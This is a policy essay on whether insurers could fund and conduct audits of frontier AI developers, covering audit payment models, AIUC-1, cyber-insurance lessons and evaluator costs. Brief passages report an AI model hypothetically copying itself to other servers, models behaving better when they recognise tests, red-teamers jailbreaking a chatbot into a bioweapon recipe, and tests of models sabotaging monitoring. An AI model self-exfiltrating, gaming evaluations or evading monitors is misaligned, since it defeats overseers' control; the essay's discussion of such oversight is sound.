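Suppose an insurer has sold a developer $2 billion of cover, and the developer can make only one of two improvements. One would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million insured loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, saving the insurer an average of $4 million a year. The other would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That would save society an average of $50 million a year but save the insurer only $2 million, because its payout is capped at $2 billion. The insurer would prefer the first improvement, and if its policy excluded the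 catastrophe, it would gain nothing from the second.

The same bias would affect what the auditors looked for. An insurer has little reason to pay for research into harm that nobody could successfully sue over, or to publish findings that would help its competitors. It might also want a favourable report if it is eager to sell the policy.

With a pooled fund, developers would pay a levy and someone else would appoint the auditors. No developer could withhold the fee from an auditor it disliked, and the auditors could examine harms that no policy covered. But if the industry ran the fund, all the developers might prefer lenient auditors, which is also the weakness of Trout's mutual. A fund under a regulator would be less open to that pressure, but politicians might try to influence whom it investigated. In either case, auditors would depend on the developers' cooperation unless they had a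 legal right of access.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these arrangements, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they say payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by developers, and at AAL-3 they would not allow developers to pay their own auditors. A pooled fund seems better for catastrophic risks, because insurance policies would not cover most of the harm. Payment by the insurer makes more sense for the ordinary losses it would bear.

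### AIUC-1, the nearest existing practice

AIUC already connects audits to insurance, but for AI agents, not frontier developers. According to Fortune (2025), it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

AIUC shares the work with outside audit firms. Schellman, the first firm it accredited, collects evidence and writes the audit report, while AIUC carries out the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Schellman, the process usually takes four to eight weeks and starts with AIUC's own team looking for gaps in the company's controls and helping to close them. AIUC has since brought in other firms. BSI, the British standards body, audits governance and operational controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation,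 says auditors must also review the agent's code, configuration and logs.

The technical tests consist of thousands of attempts to make the agent misbehave. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. The auditor would look for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that its payments have limits, and that the system records each action. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.

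A certificate can lead to insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, underwent more than 5,000 simulated attacks to earn its certificate, according to BriefGlance's *AI Gets a Safety Net*. It then received a policy covering financial losses from false statements by its agents and from leaked data. Established insurers back the policy, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive. The policy covers far smaller risks than the catastrophes Trout wants frontier developers to insure.

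AIUC does not appear to have assessed a frontier developer under the standard. It told the Financial Stability Board that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a particular agent is properly controlled. This is a good reason to test the agent, but the insurer still depends on the underlying model, which someone else would have to audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business using a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

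AIUC's founders have close links to the organisations such an audit would involve. Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Dattani later sat on METR's board, according to the author notes to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, is among AIUC's investors. These links give AIUC expertise that few insurers have. But if AIUC ever insured Anthropic based on a review by METR, the insurer, the auditor and the developer would have personal or financial ties to one another.

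AIUC also has an internal conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated (Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). He also points out that the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit will cover. AIUC's founders reply that they would suffer if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. If the established insurers would pay most of it, AIUC could still gain by collecting fees for lenient certificates.

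### Whether audits would become box-ticking

Developers may learn to satisfy the auditors without becoming safer. Once insurance depends on a test score, they have a reason to raise the score by any means, including training a model on similar questions. Zeltser sees a version of this problem in AIUC-1, where companies can meet some of the requirements on safety and society with documents alone. He adds that audit firms competing to be "fast and easy" have already damaged trust in SOC 2, a common audit of companies' data security. Another problem is that written standards tend to take years to change, while AI changes within months.

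The problem is worse for frontier AI because nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for judging whether a developer is safe. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. An auditor could therefore correctly confirm that a developer had followed its policy even if the policy was weak.

Brundage and colleagues propose standards that set lasting goals but leave auditors free to change their methods and widen an investigation when they find something suspicious. An accreditation programme would test auditors' basic knowledge and certify specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Similarly, under the U.S. House's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, licensed organisations would assess how well very large frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

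The paper also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. It would be a non-profit so that it could pay higher salaries than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Until it exists, insurers could insist on audits that meet a published standard and help pay for independent checks of the audits' quality.

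As one check, the authors suggest giving a second auditor the same access to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would catch careless work, but two auditors using the same poor test could agree and both be wrong. The authors also acknowledge that financial auditors still struggle with conflicts of interest, despite oversight by the American accounting board. Insurers could also compare audit findings with later claims. For common losses, such as leaked data, this might show within a few years which audits were worth paying for, but catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison.

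## The case that insurers will not inspect closely

Evaluators and audits are useful to an insurer only if it wants to know how risky each developer is. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, expect most insurers to manage without knowing. They base their forecast on cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer security failures. In their view, cyber insurers have spent two decades failing at much the same job that Trout wants AI insurers to do.

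### Why cyber insurance looked promising

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them. They could also update their requirements at each annual renewal, while a new regulation might take many years. A month later the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue published a similar argument about insurance in general. In the condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they point out that government regulators usually have no advantage in information and do not earn more for good results.

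The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little for security. One reason was that insurers lacked data. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal information. Similar laws and lawsuits followed. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put the average legal costs of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it and $170,000 for notifying people. Insurers covered these breaches first because they had some figures for them. Companies rarely had to report other attacks, and most did not disclose them.

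Insurers therefore knew little about ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, so insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Closer inspection would have lessened the surprise by showing insurers which customers were easy to attack, but inspectors could not have predicted how many criminals would try.

Schwarcz and Wolff partly blame the government for leaving insurers to collect the data. Congress did not pass a law requiring reports of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits for AI without waiting to see what insurers do.

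### What a questionnaire misses

Cyber insurers usually assess a customer with a long questionnaire. They ask whether the company encrypts its data, installs software updates regularly, has a plan for responding to an attack, and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A company can truthfully answer yes to every question and still be easy to break into. Schwarcz and Wolff give as examples a company that encrypts its data badly and one that forgets to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts. An attacker may need only one such account. To find it, someone has to examine how the company has set up its systems, and check again later because the settings change.

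Since the answers reveal so little about the risk, most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on better security, which cuts its expected insurance claims by $150,000. The spending is worthwhile overall. But if the insurer does not lower the premium, the insurer keeps the whole $150,000, and the company gains only by avoiding losses that the policy does not cover, such as lost business when customers leave after a breach.

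Insurers can still find serious gaps, such as missing access controls, by asking simple questions. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97 per cent had no access controls on their AI systems. But the 97 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the share among companies that had no breach. If almost all of them lacked access controls too, the lack of controls would not explain which companies were breached.

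### Why an insurer does not insist on more

Most insurers do not employ people who could examine a large company's network in depth. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to be true of AI systems. An insurer can hire a technology company to do the work, as some cyber insurers have, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that customers and their brokers dislike intrusive assessments. If one insurer wants two weeks inside a company's systems and another wants only a completed form, the company will probably choose the form. An insurer that insists on an audit would therefore probably lose customers, even if it hired outsiders to do the audit.

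In theory, the stricter insurer should win customers as well as lose them, because it can identify the safest companies and offer them lower premiums than a rival that charges everyone the same. This works only if the insurer can tell from an assessment which companies are safer, and cyber insurers often could not. Many required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication without good evidence about which of these prevented the most losses. Their own claims records did not always show which safeguards a customer had, partly because lawyers sometimes kept that information out of the records.

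Research could fill this gap, but rivals can benefit from it without paying, as they can with inspection. Suppose a $10 million study would reduce claims across the whole market by $100 million. An insurer with 5 per cent of the market would save $5 million on claims, half the cost of the study. Trout cites a 2022 article by Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz for examples of insurers failing to coordinate. The same critics describe insurers that charged too little to gain market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

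Car insurers did better. According to Trout, they jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. He thinks it helped that three insurers together had 80 per cent of the market. If those three had shared the cost of the $10 million study, they would have saved $80 million between them. Crashes are also frequent and hard to hide, so an insurer can find out whether a safety feature works. For the same reason, Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to predict the risks of self-driving cars fairly well.

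### Whether scanning and required controls have reduced losses

Trout replies that cyber insurers have started to solve their information problem. They scan customers' systems continuously and work with major cloud providers, which already hold much of the information an underwriter needs. A scan over the internet might find a server running software with a known flaw. A cloud provider may be able to see settings inside the customer's account, such as an old login that lacks multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack).

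The two sides disagree about how far this has gone. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025 that many insurers still relied on questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. Trout replied three months later. Neither side says what share of insurers scan their customers or how much the results affect premiums.

Neither side gives figures showing that scanning or required controls reduced losses. Trout says cyber insurers are profitable and their loss ratios are "well controlled", but he does not give the ratios. A loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums earned, so an insurer with $70 million in claims and $100 million in premiums has a loss ratio of 70 per cent. If it doubles its premiums and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35 per cent, although its customers are no safer. Many premiums did double or triple after the ransomware losses. Trout also treats the industry's profits as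 evidence that insurers can set prices reasonably well from crude measures such as company size, which if anything supports Schwarcz and Wolff's account of how insurers behave.

Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, but gives no figures. Companies may have adopted it simply because they feared being hacked.

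Even a fall in claims per customer would not prove that insurers made companies safer. An insurer that turns away companies without multi-factor authentication will have fewer claims even if no company changes its behaviour. Insurance can also make companies less careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Suppose a company without insurance has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. Once insured, it becomes careless and the chance rises to 4 per cent, then the insurer's requirements bring it down to 3 per cent. Those requirements have cut the insurer's expected losses by a quarter, but the company is still more likely to have a breach than it was without insurance.

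An industry can sell a lot of insurance without making its customers safer. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI liability are exaggerated. They expect AI cover to develop as cyber insurance did, which grew from small beginnings into what they describe as a $16.5 billion business in the United States alone. This forecast is therefore compatible with the sceptical article that Abraham wrote with Schwarcz.

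Wolff has since given cyber insurers more credit. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), she writes that they became better at recommending safeguards as incidents increased and data improved. She also says regulation became more active after a cyberattack on a major American oil pipeline. If insurers learn mainly from losses, however, they will be least useful against an unprecedented catastrophe.

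### What an outside scan of a developer would miss

Cyber insurers' methods would work on some of a frontier developer's ordinary computer systems. An insurer could scan the developer's public servers and require multi-factor authentication on every account that can reach the model weights. These measures would make the weights harder to steal but would reveal little about the models.

One of Trout's examples of an AI catastrophe is a model that copies itself to other servers during pre-release testing and commits several major cybercrimes. An outside scan would probably not detect the model, and red-teaming the developer's public service would not reach it. A cloud provider might notice the developer using a lot of computing power, but this would not show how the model behaved in tests. Google runs its own data centres, so an insurer might have no outside provider to ask about Google's models.

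The law firm Browne Jacobson, in an article on Mondaq, describes more detailed monitoring data that insurers could collect from an AI system in use: error and incident rates, signs that its behaviour is drifting, records of people overriding it, logs of its actions, and evidence that the operator can reverse an update. It suggests that insurers may come to require such monitoring as they now require multi-factor authentication. A developer could monitor its training runs and internal tools in a similar way, but an insurer would see the results only if the developer agreed to share them. Browne Jacobson also warns that insurers must judge how good the monitoring is, not just whether it exists. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake of the cyber questionnaires.

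Required controls are also harder to transfer to frontier models. Multi-factor authentication works much the same way at every company, and someone with access to the accounts can check whether it is on. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, there is little agreement about how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red-teaming. If an insurer required red-teaming without specifying how much, a developer could meet the requirement with either a weekend of it or six months.

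### Excluding the risk instead

An insurer that cannot assess a risk can refuse to cover it. Cyber insurers feared that one attack could affect a large share of their customers at once, because many companies depend on Windows or Amazon's cloud services. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers therefore excluded some of the largest risks, such as attacks by foreign states, and strictly limited how much cover they sold. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, since most businesses that use AI depend on models from a few developers.

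Insurers have already started to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. The figure counts requests, so it does not show how much cover has disappeared. CSIS says insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it when they could be setting standards. Wolff says in Tufts Now that some exclusions may be hard to apply, because an insurer may be unable to prove that a criminal used AI to write a piece of malicious software.

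Exclusions are especially attractive to an insurer whose customers use a frontier model but did not build it. If 10,000 customers rely on the same model, a serious fault could lead to thousands of claims. The insurer would have good reason to want the model examined, but its contracts are with the customers and give it no right to inspect the developer. It can protect itself with an exclusion or a low policy limit without the developer's consent.

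AI losses can also fall under many kinds of policy, including general liability, cyber and professional liability insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff think this will make it harder for insurers to build expertise than it was in cyber insurance, which is now mostly sold as separate policies.

### How a few very large policyholders change the argument

Cyber insurers have thousands of customers, many of them small, while an insurer of frontier developers would have only a few, all very large. This makes inspection easier to afford. If a developer bought $300 million of cover at the 6 to 10 per cent that Trout heard from insurers, it would pay $18 million to $30 million a year. An audit costing $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-2, would take 3 to 6 per cent of that premium. Boiler insurers spent a far larger share on inspection. A small company's $10,000 cyber premium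 would hardly cover a week of expert work.

But having few customers makes it harder to learn from claims. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 2 per cent chance of a claim per year, can expect about 200 claims a year and can compare the safeguards of customers that claimed with those of customers that did not. With five developers and the same chance of a claim, it would expect one claim every ten years, by which time the developers would have replaced their models many times.

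This also weakens Trout's argument that crude pricing can be good enough across all customers. Overcharging some customers and undercharging others may roughly balance out when an insurer has thousands of them, but a single bad estimate could ruin an insurer with five. An insurer of frontier developers therefore needs inspection more than a cyber insurer does, but it will have fewer chances to learn whether its inspectors are right.

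A large customer also has more power to refuse an inspection. An insurer that gets a fifth of its premiums from one developer will be reluctant to lose that developer. However, the developer can threaten to leave only if another insurer will cover it, and cover is scarce. In Tufts Now, Wolff cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance for emerging AI risks as it might need. An insurer could use this shortage to demand access in return for a higher policy limit. The developer could still refuse and carry the risk itself. Wolff notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for claims, and that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

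Sharing the risk among insurers could weaken the incentive to inspect. If ten insurers each took a tenth of a $300 million policy, each would have $30 million at stake and would prefer one of the others to pay for the inspection. They could avoid this by paying jointly for one team of evaluators, as the insurers behind American Nuclear Insurers do.

The small number of developers therefore makes close inspection more likely only if they need the insurance and cannot get it elsewhere on easier terms. That might be the case if there were a single specialised insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff's forecast is more convincing for the much larger market of businesses that use AI models, where insurers compete for thousands of customers and a customer who dislikes being inspected can switch to a rival.

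## Whether insurers could find and pay for enough evaluators

An insurer allowed to examine a frontier developer would still need evaluators and a premium large enough to pay them. Hartford could train a mechanic and keep him busy inspecting hundreds of similar boilers. Examining a frontier developer would take several specialists, each doing part of the job, and several kinds of employer already compete for them.

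### The skills one inspection needs

Capability testing measures what a model can do at its best, and much of it is software engineering. The non-profit METR's job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes connecting a model to software that lets it work on a computer, running it through tasks and checking the results carefully. If the tester's software breaks halfway through a task, the model will look less capable than it is, and an underwriter may mistake that for safety.

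Testing a model's safeguards takes a different kind of ingenuity. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, but after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Software can do most of the repetitive work in such an attack, so a small team can try many prompts. But a biologist still has to judge whether the recipe would work and how much it would help someone with no training.

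The institute has also tested models' hacking ability with a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Building a realistic test like this also requires people who know how such attacks work.

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Examining a model's internals may help when its behaviour is misleading. Researchers look for internal patterns that accompany, for example, the model's recognition that it is being tested. These methods are new, and an insurer could not yet base a price on them.

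Information security specialists would check how well the developer protects its weights and monitors its own AI systems. METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. In another advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR seeks someone to investigate incidents inside developers. An insurer would also want that skill after a claim, since the cover may depend on whether a model, a hacker or an employee caused the loss.

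Loss modelling uses these findings to estimate how likely a loss is and how much it would cost. Insurers already employ people who do this for other risks, but METR does not list it among the skills for its evaluators. It is hard to do for AI because an underwriter who knows that a model gives usable attack instructions in 3 attempts out of 100 must still estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed, what damage they would do and whether the victims could win in court. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about any setting other than the one tested.

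### How many evaluators there are

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The table gives figures for four of them. The figures come from CNBC (2026), METR's staff page, the AI Security Institute's *About* page and an announcement by Alice (2026), which tests AI systems for developers and other businesses.

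| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Under 50 full-time, with 25 listed as technical staff | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| Vals AI | About 30, up from 8 earlier in 2026 | $40 million from investors in August 2026 |
| Alice | More than 150 researchers | Nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue |

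These numbers overstate how many evaluators an insurer could use. The AI Security Institute works for the government. Alice's figure comes from its own publicity, and its business includes detecting fraud and extremism on large websites. Vals AI measures how well models do professional tasks, which helps a business choose a model but reveals little about catastrophes. Irregular, a security company that runs simulated attacks for OpenAI and Anthropic, is closer to what an insurer needs. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million from investors but gave no staff numbers.

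Evaluators are now gaining funding faster than staff. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. The $71 million is not directly comparable, because donors can spread a commitment over several years, but it should let METR hire many more staff. Vals AI roughly quadrupled its staff within a year, so a small evaluator can grow quickly when it has the funds. Training people to judge a frontier developer's safeguards probably takes longer than hiring them.

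In its advert for evaluation staff, METR says that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require. Underwriting would require much the same, because an insurer has to decide by the renewal date and needs to examine every developer in a similar way if it is going to charge them different prices.

Insurers would be competing for evaluators with employers that are already looking for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Six people from Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or sabotage their overseers, will spend four months at OpenAI, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. OpenAI also has agreements with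 METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In Britain, the 2026 Budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million and set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

### What evaluators earn

METR offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year for the evaluation job. In another advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR says it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than the stated range. Its *Careers* page calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but base salary is only part of what a developer pays. According to The New York Times, many of the AI Security Institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars.

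The AI Security Institute pays far less than METR. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $195,000), according to its job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). It has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, so some good evaluators will accept much less than the market rate. The New York Times reports that some of them call the work a government "tour of duty".

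An insurer might find it harder to attract people on those terms, because someone who gives up a lot of money to advise a government on catastrophic risk may not do the same to improve an insurer's loss ratio. A mutual with an explicit safety purpose might appeal more. An ordinary insurer would probably have to pay at least what METR pays, which could mean paying a young engineer more than the senior underwriter who uses the engineer's report.

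Higher pay would help insurers recruit evaluators, but it cannot quickly produce experts with no connection to the developers. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising partly limited its recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so steeply. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that former employees may still hold shares in a developer because they usually cannot sell them for some time. An insurer that hired such a person would have to keep them off inspections of their old employer, and with only a handful of developers to examine, that would leave much of their time unused.

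### What insurers sell now

The cover now on sale is too small to support much inspection. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the largest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in large estimates, but $50 million would cover only 0.5% of even a $10 billion claim.

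George Lewin-Smith runs Testudo, a British AI insurer affiliated with the Lloyd's of London insurance market. He said that the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. If he is right, the main obstacle to larger policies is a shortage of insurers willing to risk that much, rather than developers' refusal to pay.

Insurers often price AI policies by running simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes, which the newspaper calls a de facto audit. This works best for small, common errors. For example, if a customer-service agent wrongly grants a refund in 2 of 1,000 simulated conversations, the average refund is $50, and the agent will handle a million real conversations, the insurer can expect losses of about $100,000.

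Simulation is less useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters. If 1,000 simulated conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A million real conversations could then produce about 3,000 failures. This calculation assumes that the simulations resemble real use, but someone trying to misuse a model will look for conversations that the testers did not think of. So although an insurer can use simulation to price the refunds reasonably, it still needs to examine a frontier developer closely.

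Much AI cover involves no such test. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning it falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers that cover AI unintentionally are unlikely to have examined the systems involved.

### What the premium could pay for

Trout's rate of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit was for cover of a few hundred million dollars. The table applies it to smaller and larger policies too, although the real rate might change with size. The last two columns use the shares of premium that the New York insurers spent from 1937 to 1941 on inspecting machinery (18.1 per cent) and boilers (41.3 per cent).

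| Policy limit | Yearly premium | Inspection money at 18.1% | Inspection money at 41.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $3–5 million | $0.5–0.9 million | $1.2–2.1 million |
| $300 million | $18–30 million | $3.3–5.4 million | $7.4–12.4 million |
| $2 billion | $120–200 million | $22–36 million | $50–83 million |

Apollo's work at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much effort an inspection would take. Six people will spend four months, or two person-years in total, studying one question, whether models try to sabotage the company's controls. An inspection that gave the same effort to each of five areas (dangerous abilities, safeguards, model internals, security and company records) would take ten person-years.

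Ten people at METR's advertised salaries would cost $2.9 million to $5 million a year, or $4 million to $7 million with 40 per cent added for benefits, travel and offices. That excludes computing, which developers let METR use for free. The AI Security Institute spends up to £660,000 a year for each member of its technical staff, including grants and policy work. At that rate, ten people would cost nearly $9 million. Both totals are consistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million dollars a year for an audit at AAL-3.

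A narrower check could cost much less. Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends grants, lists $200,000 for Apart Research, which is running a six-month project to test whether models manipulate people. An insurer with a $50 million policy could afford several checks like that, or an audit at AAL-1, but not the ten-person inspection, which would cost from 80 per cent of the premium to more than twice the premium.

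If the premium is 8 per cent of the limit and an inspection costs $5.5 million, the middle of each range, the limit would have to be about $170 million to keep inspection within the boiler insurers' share, and about $380 million to keep it within the machinery share. Trout thinks a few insurers might offer cover of that size, but it is several times what Munich Re offers.

The boiler insurers' share may be too high for AI insurers, though. Boiler insurers could spend that much on inspection because their losses were so low. If an AI insurer collected $24 million a year for a $300 million policy, spent 41.3 per cent on inspection and needed another 30 per cent for commissions, administration and profit, it would have about $6.9 million left for claims. That would cover one claim for the full limit about every 43 years, and nobody knows whether frontier developers are that safe.

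The inspection also has to prevent enough losses to justify its cost. If its only benefit were to make a full-limit claim less likely, the break-even point would be:

Required fall in yearly chance of a claim = cost of inspection / policy limit

To pay for itself, a $5.5 million inspection would have to reduce the chance of a full claim by 11 percentage points on a $50 million policy, 1.8 points on a $300 million policy and less than 0.3 points on a $2 billion policy. An 11-point reduction is impossible if the premium is roughly right, because an insurer charging 6 to 10 per cent must think the chance of a full claim is lower than that. An inspection can also pay for itself by showing the insurer which developers to refuse, but there are so few developers that this would rarely justify the cost on a small policy.

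A developer could pay for the inspection separately. Fitch's boiler formula already had one charge for visits and another for the risk, and a frontier developer can easily afford $7 million. It might want to pay, because the Wall Street Journal reports that insurers sell policies to the largest AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, and a policy would be more reassuring if it followed a thorough examination instead of a questionnaire. But, as with a voluntary mutual, the most reckless developer would be the least likely to agree.

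An insurer could afford enough evaluators if each developer bought $2 billion of cover. Five developers would then pay $600 million to $1 billion a year in total, and even the machinery share would provide at least $109 million for inspection. That is more than the AI Security Institute's £66 million yearly budget, and would pay for about 150 evaluators at the top of METR's salary range. The insurer would need only 50 to inspect all five developers with teams of ten, but that is still twice the number of technical staff METR lists. It could probably hire them over a few years. If it recruited mostly from METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute, however, fewer evaluators would publish their findings, because those it hired would report to the insurer instead.

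### Hiring, contracting or pooling

An insurer that hired its own evaluators would keep what they learned from year to year and could send them back when a developer released a new model. But it would have to recruit in all five fields at once, and a $5.5 million team would cost about 23 per cent of the $24 million premium on a single $300 million policy. That is somewhat above the machinery share but well below the boiler insurers' share. Hiring makes most sense for a specialist that covers several developers, such as the mutual Trout proposes.

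An insurer could start sooner by contracting, since it could hire a biologist for a month and a security team for three weeks, but suitable contractors are hard to find. METR relies on donations and does not take money from AI companies, and it might not want to work for their insurers either. Commercial evaluators usually have developers as customers. One of them, Alice, says it works with eight of the ten leading AI model developers and helps them strengthen their models before release, so an insurer that hired Alice might be paying it to judge its own work.

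Contractors would also have little control over the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although under the evaluators' own standard at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Insurers might get more time, because they can examine a developer before the annual renewal, when no release is imminent. But they would still face the same rush each time a new model changed the risk.

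Insurers would make the best use of the few available evaluators by forming a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. If three insurers each sent ten people to each of five developers, they would need 150 evaluators, whereas a pool that sent one team of ten to each developer would need 50. The pool could also reuse its tests across developers.

Koivula and Tlaie point to a German precedent from the same years as Hartford. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the inspection organisations now known as TÜV. Through it, the founders shared inspectors whom they could not each have hired full-time. The serious weakness of a similar pool for AI would be that every insurer relied on the same team's judgement, so all of them would underprice any fault that team missed.

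For now, contracting is the only realistic option because no insurer sells enough cover to a frontier developer to pay for a permanent team. A pool would be better once several insurers offered policies of a few hundred million dollars.

The most useful evidence would come from one full inspection tied to a real policy. The insurer would record how many working days the evaluators needed, what they cost, and whether their findings changed the price or conditions of the cover. If the estimate of ten person-years proved about right and the findings changed the terms, insurers could plan for a team of roughly 50 people and fund it from policies of a few hundred million dollars each. Insurers would have little reason to hire evaluators if the inspection did not change the terms.

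## What access each underwriting question needs

Ten skilled inspectors would learn little about a frontier developer with only the access a paying customer gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what else the developer could give them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, and the paper is an attempt to define it.

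It is about testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack. An underwriter has other questions, including whether someone could steal the weights, whether copyright holders will sue, and whether the developer has had undisclosed incidents. For several of these, an evaluator would learn more from the developer's records than from the model.

### Access to the model, information and time

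Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it separately, because a developer can provide plenty of one but little of another.

Charnock and colleagues place model access on a scale from black-box through grey-box to white-box. Their black-box category is wider than usual, and includes versions of the model without safety training, the option to switch filters off, and the chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers). Others would call access to an unfiltered model grey-box, but Charnock and colleagues reason that the evaluator is still only sending in text and reading what comes back.

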